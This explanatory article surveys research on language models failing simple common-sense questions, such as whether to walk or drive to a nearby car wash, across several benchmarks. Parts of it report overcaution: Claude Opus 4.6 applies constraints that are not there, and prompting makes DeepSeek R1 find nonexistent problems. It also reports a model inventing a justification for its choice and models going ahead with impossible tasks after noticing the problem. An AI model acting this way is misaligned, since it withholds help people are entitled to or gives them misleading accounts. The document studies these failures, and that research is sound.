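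Contamination makes good scores on these puzzles hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored unusually well on the cousin problem, at around 40 per cent, but Anthropic released it after the researchers had published the first set of questions. The researchers suspect its training data included similar ones. They also think leaked test questions may explain why models that failed the Alice problem scored so well on standard exams.

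### Right once, but not every time

The models that failed the Alice question are now old. For the newest models, the best evidence on easy questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 544 elementary questions, some with pictures, in groups of four close variants, and tested 18 models several times on each question. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

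The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single attempt. When the researchers required a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. The highest score was 92.4 per cent, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet all five could solve every group at least some of the time.

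These failures are therefore mostly failures of performance. A model that solves a problem on one attempt and not on the next probably has the ability but doesn't use it reliably. The test also somewhat understates how well models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. Only 4 of the 136 groups concern common sense and physical reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about errands like the car wash.

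Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. That makes sense if the model never took in the relevant detail. Someone who hasn't noticed that one mug is cold won't find out by thinking harder, although a person can look again.

Models make some visual errors consistently. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows models a long run of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times out of three that there was too little space. They also described the chains on a horse-drawn plough as slack, although the chains were taut and pulling the load.

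Elorian picked these examples to show failures, and some are stronger evidence than others. In one, the models had to say from which side of a painting a traveller entered the scene. The expected answer was the bottom edge, but all three models said the lower-left side, which a reasonable person could also say. Their answers about the bookshelf are harder to defend. Either the models didn't see the gaps on the crowded shelf, or they saw them but didn't connect them with the question. We can't tell which from their answers alone.

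### Nested sentences and overlong reasoning

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses grammar to give a clear comparison between immediate answers and reasoning in text. It ttests models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and on sentences with the same structures but odd actions, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The models are asked who did what. The deepest sentences have seven nouns followed by seven verbs, which the reader has to match up from the inside out.

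The prompt allowed only a short answer with no explanation, so models that weren't thinking had to answer immediately. The table gives the scores on the easiest questions about the deepest sentences.

| Model | Ordinary sentences: immediate | Ordinary: with thinking | Odd sentences: immediate | Odd: with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9% | 94.6% | 43.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6% | 79.1% | 32.7% | 69.0% |
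| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6% | 89.5% | 20.1% | 68.8% |

These results strongly support the forced-answer account. The gains are very large, and two of the three comparisons use the same model in both modes. When the models answered at once, they did much better if the sentence described something likely, which suggests that they were partly guessing from what dogs and cats usually do. With thinking, Claude's gap between likely and unlikely sentences fell from 38 points to 3, while DeepSeek's fell only from 26 to 21.

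Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 49 points from thinking on the odd sentences but only 1.5 on SimpleBench. Part of the reason must be that the model could already write out its steps on SimpleBench. Also, untangling a nested sentence takes patience, but all the information needed is on the page, whereas common-sense questions usually leave some of it out.

Thinking lowered scores on the shortest sentences. Gemini's score on the easiest questions about ordinary sentences fell from 97.2 to 80.0 per cent, too big a drop to be chance with 120 questions. Claude's score on slightly harder questions about odd sentences fell from 95.0 to 82.5 per cent.

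Madhusudan and colleagues attribute some of these losses to overthinking, but their main example is doubtful. The models had to count the distinct entities in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case." The expected answer was three: the lawyer, the judge and the mayor. Every reasoning model answered four because it also counted the case. DeepSeek repeated itself over 2,658 tokens, considered three, and returned to four. Claude rechecked its count several times and got four each time. Neither model abandoned an answer it had settled on, and four is defensible because a legal case can count as an entity. The models may have lost marks here for reading the question more literally than intended.

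That explanation can't account for Gemini's drop on the easiest questions, which ask only who did what and involve no counting. Something about the thinking mode made Gemini worse at a task it could do almost perfectly without thinking.

In one deep sentence about vehicles, the grammar means that a bicycle orbited an ambulance. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", which is what a different vehicle did, and its reasoning cited the answer's plausibility as a reason for choosing it. In another sentence, a teacher reads a mailman his rights. Gemini declined to name anyone and wrote that nobody in the sentence did this directly. Claude identified the teacher in 601 tokens and DeepSeek in 3,498.

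Gemini had time to think in both cases, and the sentence stated the answer, but the model still answered according to what usually happens. The car-wash question doesn't state the deciding fact, so a model that tends towards the usual answer has less evidence against it.

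## How a short distance outweighs an unstated requirement

In February 2026, Wunderlich put the car-wash question to 53 models through Opper, a company that connects software developers to many models. On a single run, 11 models chose driving and 42 chose walking. Over ten further runs, only 5 models chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 never chose it. Only 7 models chose driving more often than the 10,000 people in Wunderlich's poll, 71.5 per cent of whom chose it.

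Ten failures can't show that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to a model, though Wunderlich concludes this about the 33 models that never gave it. A model that chooses driving one time in ten would still fail all ten runs about 35 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the 33, yet it usually answered correctly with Jo's template.

Wunderlich thinks the models have learned to treat a short distance as a reason to walk and can't override this habit, a tendency that Wu and colleagues call salience bias. The survey can't test this explanation by itself, because the distance was always 50 metres and the car always had to make the trip. Li and colleagues changed both the distance and whether the car had to make the trip.

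### Did the models choose before they reasoned?

Wunderlich required every model to give a reason as well as a choice, but doesn't say which came first. If the choice came first, any model that wasn't already reasoning in private answered immediately, and the forced-answer account could explain the result. If the reason came first, each model had at least a sentence to notice the car.

The replies, published as Opper's *10x run results*, don't show whether the models reasoned before choosing. One from GPT-OSS-20B ends "Therefore, walking is the recommended option", which sounds as if the reasoning came first, but a model could write the same sentence to defend a choice it had already made.

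Some models stated the requirement and still recommended walking. In five of its ten replies, Claude Opus 4.1 invented a preliminary trip on foot to look at the car wash, pay or prepare. Most of the five also said that the car would have to go there anyway. If the reason came before the choice, the model ignored the deciding fact it had already written down. Otherwise, it seems to have made up the trip to justify its choice.

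Grok 4.1 Fast allows a cleaner comparison, because Wunderlich tested it with and without reasoning. It chose driving in 8 of 10 runs with reasoning and in none without it. All eight correct replies mention that the car has to be at the car wash. The forced-answer account predicts these results.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, also says in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. Some of the failures in Wunderlich's survey may have this cause, since it used each provider's default settings.

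But there are exceptions in both directions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model with no reasoning mode, was right every time. Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice and GPT-OSS-120B once, though both are reasoning models. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks describes an April 2026 run in which DeepSeek R1 reached the correct answer in its reasoning, then began to treat the question as a riddle and finally recommended walking.

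### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blame the question. IBM quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example", and Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, thinks an intentionally murky question is bound to confuse a model.

This complaint has a serious argument behind it. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners normally assume a speaker is cooperative, and so has a reason for asking. Someone whose car is in the driveway has no obvious reason to ask whether to walk to a car wash, so a listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash, or that an employee will come to collect it. Walking is then a sensible answer, and some of the 28.5 per cent of people who chose it may have had such a situation in mind. Others may have pressed a button without thinking, since they had nothing to gain from a careful answer.

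The models' replies don't fit this defence very well. A reply based on the assumption that the car was already at the car wash could have included that assumption, but the usual reply is about the fuel and trouble saved by not starting the car. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies included several warnings that driving would make the car dirtier just before its wash, which makes sense only if the car is somewhere else.

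The question is also famous. Danilevsky says it no longer works as a test because models have learned the answer from Reddit. If so, they learned it unevenly, since 36 of the 49 votes still went to walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models that the company ran after the survey. A correct answer to a famous question is still weak evidence of common sense. A better test would use many unfamiliar errands whose answers people agree on.

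### How distance affects a first impression

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. This allowed them to read the exact probability that a model gives to each possible next word. They asked about a car wash 100 metres away, added the word "Final:" after the question, and compared the probability of "walk" with the probability of "drive". The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the model's score:

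s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model is more likely to choose walking than driving, and a negative score means the reverse. Each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. At a score of 2.2, walking is about nine times as likely as driving, while at −2.4, driving is about eleven times as likely as walking.

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six, with an average of −2.4.

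The researchers also asked about filling up at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three errands, the six failing models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The tyre errand is a poor test because Li and colleagues count driving as the correct answer, but later in the same study they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of an invalid option.

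They then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about a trip to a coffee shop. You should walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, so the score should start positive and fall below zero as the distance grows. For the car wash, the score should be negative at every distance.

If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its car-wash curve would be flat and would stay on the driving side. Li and colleagues found instead that in every model, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but sat lower. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The relationship is roughly:

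car-wash score at distance d ≈ coffee score at distance d + a fixed shift

Here are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
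| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

When the destination is ten metres away, Qwen3-32B rates walking about 4,400 times as likely as driving if the errand is coffee, and about 130 times as likely if it is a car wash. Changing the errand cuts the odds of walking by a factor of 33, but a car wash requires the car, so it should rule walking out. The model behaves as if the need for the car were one more consideration to weigh against the short distance.

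GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommends driving because it favours walking only slightly, even when the destination is a coffee shop ten metres away. A modest shift is therefore enough to put its whole curve on the driving side. That shift is smaller than Qwen3-32B's and only a quarter the size of Qwen3-4B's, so the errand affects GPT-OSS-120B less than it affects some of the models that fail.

The downward slope proves little by itself. A person would also be surer about driving to a car wash 100 kilometres away than to one down the road, because the distance gives a second reason to drive. The stronger evidence against the models is that six of the seven curves start on the walking side, and the exception is due more to a weak preference for walking than to a strong response to the errand.

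A model can weigh a requirement in this way and still be right nearly all the time. In another test, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The curves again had similar shapes with and without the requirement, but the requirement shifted them more, relative to the effect of the low price. Five of the six models chose correctly at every price. When the user had to get a heavy purchase home, four of the six chose correctly at every distance.

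The shift doesn't show that the models know the car has to be there. The coffee questions don't mention a car, and the word "car" alone may make "drive" a more likely next word. A comparison with a question about buying a gift card at the car wash would have been more informative, because both questions would then mention the same place.

This experiment also doesn't show whether the models would correct their answers if they could reason first. "Final:" comes straight after the question and the models write no reasoning, so the score measures an immediate answer. A defender of the forced-answer account can therefore accept all of these curves as a description of first impressions, which consist of a preference for walking that fades with distance and an added influence from the errand.

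One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better when it had to answer immediately than when it wrote out a reply, which is the opposite of what the forced-answer account predicts. In its written replies, it chose driving in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's survey, and it was among the worst models on errands like the car wash in Li and colleagues' other tests. The comparison is loose, because the distances and wordings differ and a model that has learned to reason first may behave oddly when researchers skip that step. But it's a good reason not to treat the score after "Final:" as a guide to what a model will tell a user.

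### Which requirements do models miss?

The car wash is only one example, so Li and colleagues assembled 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), to find out how common the problem is. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated requirement conflicts with a tempting cue, such as a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a business whose name sounds suitable. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and another language model graded the answers. Two people regraded 300 replies to prompts with such a conflict and agreed with the grader about 90 per cent of the time.

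| What the model has to notice | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability: the method can't do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: something makes the option unsafe or impossible | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| Scope: the business doesn't offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
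| Procedure: a step or time limit stands in the way | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Models usually noticed hidden requirements, but presence requirements were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4 per cent of the presence questions right and GPT-5.4 got 60.6. Reasoning models varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.1 per cent, DeepSeek R1 at 57.8 and GPT-OSS-120B at 31.7. R1 always reasons before it answers, so a lack of time to think is a poor explanation for its mistakes.

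It isn't clear why presence is so hard. A supporter of the missing-understanding account could say that the model has to keep track of the car while the user walks away from it, whereas a sofa's weight is a familiar fact about sofas. This is difficult to test with the benchmark because it combines presence only with cues about distance and speed, never with a low price or a suitable-sounding name. Short distances were the most misleading cue overall, so some of the difficulty may come from the distance rather than the type of requirement.

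Li and colleagues also wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. The car wash, for example, is 50 metres from the user's front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 per cent as the cue weakened.

The unused-knowledge account predicts this rise, but so does a much simpler explanation. If the car wash is two miles away, a model will recommend driving even if it never accounts for the need to bring the car. To show that a weaker distance cue lets the model use that requirement, the researchers would have to make the distance less prominent without making it longer.

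Correct answers in general are similarly weak evidence, because a model may simply favour driving. HOB includes 141 prompts in which the requirement no longer applies, such as a trip to buy a gift card, and average accuracy on those was only 73.9 per cent. Some models may therefore have chosen the more cautious option by default. But the two versions of a HOB question differ in length by ten words on average, so other differences in wording could also have changed the answers.

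### Pairs that differ by a word or two

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to remove this doubt. It has 100 pairs of almost identical questions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can easily carry, which reverses the sensible choice.

The researchers chose the pairs with the help of trained human raters. Five people judged each version of a question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four preferred the same option and they were reasonably confident. Two other people checked that nothing else relevant had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Removing the questions on which people disagreed answers much of the complaint about ambiguity.

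The car wash scenario seems to have failed HOB's human checks, since its identifier appears in a list of 15 scenarios that failed even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues don't say which check it failed. The raters may have disagreed about the car or the gift card, or found the wording unnatural.

Ten models answered every question seven times, using their default reasoning settings. The researchers then worked out each model's selectivity, which can be written as:

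S = P(obeys the constraint | it applies) − P(obeys the constraint | it does not apply)

The vertical bar means "given that". GPT-5.4 chose the demanding option 92 per cent of the time when the constraint applied and 31 per cent of the time when nothing required it, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always answers "drive" scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that always answers "walk" (0 − 0). Only a model that changes its answer whenever the constraint disappears can score 1.

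| Who answered | Obeys the constraint when it applies | Obeys it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Always chooses the demanding option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

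DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is well within the margin of error on its score, which runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The human score is also slightly inflated, because the same people's ratings decided which questions stayed in the test. Still, the best models score about as well as people on these questions, and most of the others score well below them.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the second column of numbers matters. It had the best score when the constraint applied, but it ranks fourth among the models on selectivity (Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.826, is third). It usually chose the demanding option both times in 19 of the 100 pairs, and there was no pair in which it usually missed the constraint. It therefore makes the reverse of the car-wash mistake, taking precautions the situation doesn't call for.

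All ten models applied nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that models choose the convenient option whenever a prominent detail suggests it. Outside the presence questions, their more common error was being too cautious.

The models still made the old mistake on the presence questions. On average, the ten models obeyed the constraint with a probability of 0.73, compared with between 0.92 and nearly 1 for the other kinds of question. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

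GPT-5.4 is an extreme case. It satisfied the constraint in 47 per cent of its answers to presence questions and in almost all of its answers to every other kind. A general failure to think before answering should cause errors on every kind of question, unless GPT-5.4 can answer the other kinds immediately.

Li and colleagues conclude that "frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem", but some of the models they tested did better than this suggests. On the 16 presence questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the constraint essentially every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96 per cent of the time. These models were available in July 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

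Another version of each question added a clause stating the missing fact, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". This raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.87 to 0.98 and Llama 4 Scout's from 0.80 to 0.97. To check whether extra words alone would help, the researchers also tried an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's grey fabric. It made almost no difference.

So these models could usually act on the requirement once someone stated it, even though the tempting cue was still in the question. This suggests that they had failed to bring up the fact when they needed it. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4.1's replies less well, since they mentioned the requirement and still recommended walking. Perhaps models give more weight to a fact in the question than to one they come up with halfway through an argument for walking.

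### Does thinking step by step improve selectivity?

If haste causes these errors, telling a model to reason first should raise its selectivity. Li and colleagues tested this with four models by putting one of several instructions before each question and measuring how each model's score changed from its ordinary score.

| Instruction | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
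| Think step by step before answering | +0.009 | +0.001 | −0.013 | +0.004 |
| List the conditions the goal requires | −0.019 | −0.044 | +0.027 | −0.010 |
| Break the goal into steps or resources | −0.056 | −0.014 | +0.010 | +0.041 |
| Imagine that the most prominent resource or place were missing | −0.070 | +0.009 | +0.026 | −0.311 |

Thinking step by step changed selectivity by at most about 0.01. Among the twelve results in the first three rows, only DeepSeek R1's small gain from breaking the goal into steps was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

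The last instruction, to imagine that something was missing, did the most harm. It made DeepSeek R1 choose the demanding option 31 percentage points more often when the constraint didn't apply, but barely changed how often it did so when the constraint applied. Encouraging a model to look for hidden problems can therefore make it find problems that don't exist. A test made up only of car-wash questions, where the constraint applies, would have missed this effect.

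The top row at first seems to count against the forced-answer account. GPT-5.4 got more than half of the presence questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. Yet telling it to think step by step raised its overall rate of obeying applicable constraints by only 0.004.

But the experiment may not have made any of the models reason more before answering. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B are reasoning models, which reason by default, so telling them to think may add nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have a thinking mode that developers normally have to switch on, and Li and colleagues left the settings at their defaults.

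Another difficulty is that CORE-100 tells models to put their choice, A or B, on the first line of the reply. If a model follows this rule without thinking in private first, any steps it writes come after the choice and can't affect it, so an instruction to think first conflicts with the required format. In the main test, at least 99.3 per cent of each model's replies gave the choice in a form that the scoring program could read, so the models evidently generally followed the format.

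The results therefore show that adding this sentence to the prompt doesn't fix the problem under these conditions. They provide little evidence about what would happen if a model that normally answers at once had to reason first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary how much reasoning the models could do. The uncertainty ranges also allow for modest effects, from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.6.

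Results on HOB suggest that the format matters. Models could reply in their own words on HOB, so they could list the conditions before making a recommendation. Li and colleagues counted a prompt as solved only if all ten replies were correct. When instructed to list the conditions, GPT-5.4 solved 82.4 per cent of the prompts in which a constraint applied, up from 71.8 per cent. It also improved on prompts without the constraint, from 58.9 to 70.9 per cent, whereas a model that had only become more cautious should have done worse on them. On CORE-100, the same instruction made GPT-5.4 slightly less selective, if it had any effect.

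This fits the forced-answer account, but it's hard to be confident. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions and grading, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one factor. The instruction also didn't help every model on HOB. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, but its score on prompts where a constraint applied fell from 66.9 to 57.0. The entire gain came from other prompts, especially those where a constraint no longer applied.

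## Whether the model already knows what it fails to use

Li and colleagues found that models can often use a missing fact once the question states it. The unused-knowledge account is the stronger claim that the models already had the fact before the question stated it.

A researcher can test that claim by taking a question a model has failed, removing the misleading details, and asking for the missing fact. If the model still answers incorrectly, it probably doesn't have the fact. Hagendorff and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3, and Wu and colleagues ran it on a larger scale with SaliTrap, their set of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out.

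### Carrying sand in a funnel

In one SaliTrap request, a user has to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand, and the only container is a funnel that must stay open at the bottom. Each load can weigh up to 8 kilograms, and each trip costs 8 yuan. The user asks for the number of trips and the total cost. The sand would run out of the funnel, but the tempting answer is 38 trips for 304 yuan.

| Why the request is impossible | Example | Requests | Average avoidance, 12 models |
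|---|---|---|---|
| A tool lacks a property the task needs | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 195 | 21.8% |
| The setting stops the tool from working | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 164 | 22.9% |
| Time or biology rules it out | Studying to raise the mark on a past exam | 301 | 31.4% |
| A rule or institution rules it out | Paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens | 485 | 31.3% |

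Another language model graded the replies. A reply counted as avoiding the trap only if it pointed out the problem early and left out the pointless planning. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8 per cent, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30 per cent.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it early but went ahead | Failed outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
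| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |

(The last column probably includes replies that noticed the trap late. Another of the published scores implies that there were some, and the other two columns leave no room for them.)

These scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues tried the requests on four strong models while building the test, kept those that caused failures, and disguised the trap further when a model detected it too easily. They also didn't collect human answers for comparison.

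The grading is strict too. The student who wants to improve a past exam mark also mentions the fee for a retake. A helpful reply might explain that the old mark can't change and then plan for the retake, but the grader could count that as going along with an impossible request.

Even so, the middle column contains some of the best evidence for unused knowledge. GLM-5.1 identified the trap early in 71 per cent of its replies, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7, at 68 per cent. GLM-5.1 scored only half as high because it usually went ahead with the task anyway. If a model explains that a funnel can't hold sand and then schedules the workers, it evidently knows enough about funnels but responds to the user in the wrong way.

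Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 went ahead 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising the trap, but they leave out every reply in which a model recognised the trap and declined. With those replies included, GLM-5.1 went ahead in 62 per cent of the replies where it noticed the trap early, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 20 per cent.

The requests contain six irrelevant numbers on average, and models did worse on requests with more of them. To describe this, the researchers propose a simple model in which each number pulls against the evidence for the trap:

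P(avoid the trap) = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ − λ₁ − λ₂ − … − λₘ))

Here μ is the strength of the evidence that something is wrong, m is how many numbers the request contains, and λ is how strongly each number pulls the model toward the trap. Each number multiplies the odds of avoiding the trap by e^−λ. If that factor were 0.9, six numbers would reduce a 50 per cent chance of avoiding the trap to about 35 per cent.

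The formula resembles what Li and colleagues found for the car wash, where models treated the need for the car as one consideration among several. But it is an assumption about how models behave, not a measurement of what happens inside them. The trend also comes from comparing different requests, and those with more numbers may be harder for other reasons, although the trend appeared in all four types.

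### Asking again without the distraction

Wu and colleagues then returned to the replies that had noticed the trap early but gone ahead, and questioned four of the models again in three ways:

- **A hint.** The original request came with a warning that its premise might be impossible, and the model had to say whether it was feasible before answering.
- **A reveal.** The model learned that the request was a trap. It had to find the impossible premise and explain it, without doing the task.
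- **The bare fact.** The researchers removed the request altogether, gave the model the sentence that describes the impossibility, and asked for a judgement on it.

The table shows how often the new reply passed.

| Second question | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Reveal | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Bare fact | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

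They conclude that the bias is a failure of "elicitation, not competence", meaning the models have the knowledge but the misleading request suppresses it. The high recovery rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

All these replies had already mentioned the problem, so the researchers were checking for knowledge that the models had just shown. To pass the second time, a model mainly had to stop doing the task. The reveal told it to stop, and the question about the bare fact gave it no task. That question also states the answer, so a model that agreed with every statement would pass. Including false statements would have shown whether the models could tell true from false, but the researchers report no such check.

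The hint is a fairer test because it doesn't reveal what is wrong, or even that anything is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that test only 60 per cent of the time.

The bigger gap is that nobody questioned the models again about their outright failures, which made up 29 to 60 per cent of replies, depending on the model. If a model lacks some piece of common sense, the evidence should be among those failures. Wu and colleagues concede in an appendix that comparing replies in this way doesn't establish a causal claim about a model's internal knowledge.

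### A general reminder

A second experiment does cover the outright failures. The researchers put one of three general instructions before every request and tested two models on the full set.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1: avoided | GLM-5.1: failed outright | DeepSeek V4 Pro: avoided | DeepSeek V4 Pro: failed outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check that the tools, materials and conditions allow the task | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
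| Judge the premise in one sentence, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Beware of a hidden impossible premise | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

Outright failures almost disappeared, even though the instructions never mentioned funnels or compasses. So the models seem to have had most of the relevant facts, even when their first replies showed no sign of them. This supports the unused-knowledge account better than the re-questioning does.

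None of the instructions tested eliminated these failures. Even with the most effective one, GLM-5.1 failed to avoid the trap in 43 per cent of its replies and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 57 per cent. In most of those replies, the model noticed the problem and carried on anyway. This was even more common when the models had to judge the premise in one sentence. The researchers suspect that the rigid format led the models to give a perfunctory verdict and then ignore it.

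Another problem is that every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would do well. Such a model would annoy a user who asked about moving sand in a bucket by objecting to the container needlessly. Li and colleagues' selectivity measure is meant to detect this, but it can't be calculated for SaliTrap, which has no possible requests.

The forced-answer account can explain part of these results, since all three instructions make the model reason about the premise before planning. But DeepSeek R1 reasons before every answer and still failed outright on 59.7 per cent of the requests. Its reasoning could have covered the premise but usually dealt with other things.

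### The wolf, the goat and the cabbage

Sometimes a model's own knowledge distracts it. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, Newman gave GPT-4 an old puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The wolf can't stay alone with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage. GPT-4 solved it. In a new chat, Newman changed one rule so that the wolf could stay with the goat but not with the cabbage.

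The altered puzzle has the same structure as the original. In each, one item can't stay with either of the others. It is the goat in the original and the cabbage in the altered version. If we call that item X and the others Y and Z, the same steps solve both puzzles:

1. Take X across and come back alone.
2. Take Y across and bring X back.
3. Take Z across and come back alone.
4. Take X across.

GPT-4 took the goat first, which left the wolf with the cabbage. Newman corrected it several times, and each time it apologised and then took the goat first again. Once, it repeated the rule about the wolf and the cabbage, then wrote that leaving them together was fine because a wolf is no threat to a cabbage. When Newman finally ruled out starting with the goat, GPT-4 started with the wolf and left the goat with the cabbage.

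Newman then opened another chat and called the three items a bleem, a fleem and a gleem. GPT-4 solved the puzzle perfectly.

GPT-4 had a method for this kind of puzzle, and the method worked with words it had probably never seen in one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as the near-exact reproduction of earlier text, which usually works only when the wording changes little, so GPT-4 did more than memorise. Newman doesn't credit it with reasoning here, and thinks it fitted a known answer to new names. But the altered puzzle required only fitting the known answer to new roles, which GPT-4 could do when the words "wolf", "goat" and "cabbage" didn't interfere.

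More room to write didn't help, because GPT-4 used it to repeat the same solution. GPT-4 had common sense about wolves, but followed it instead of a rule it had just repeated. The car-wash mistake is the reverse, because the stated distance outweighs the everyday fact.

This was one conversation with one model, though Newman found that regenerating answers generally made little difference. Recent models do better on altered versions. *GIM* (2026), a set of difficult test problems, includes one with weight limits and a dove that provides lift when the traveller holds it. With the dove, the traveller can carry an animal and the cabbage together, so three crossings are enough. Four leading models, each at its highest thinking setting, averaged 0.796 out of 1 on this problem.

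### Puzzles made easier

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of Newman's test. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made small changes that removed the difficulty. They also reworded 64 of these easy versions, keeping the logic but changing the setting.

One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If only one colour is left, the other two counts are both zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of three at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4,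 and none of these is a multiple of three.

The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The rewording has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch teams in the same way.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
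| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Average of nine models | 68% | 52% | 62% |

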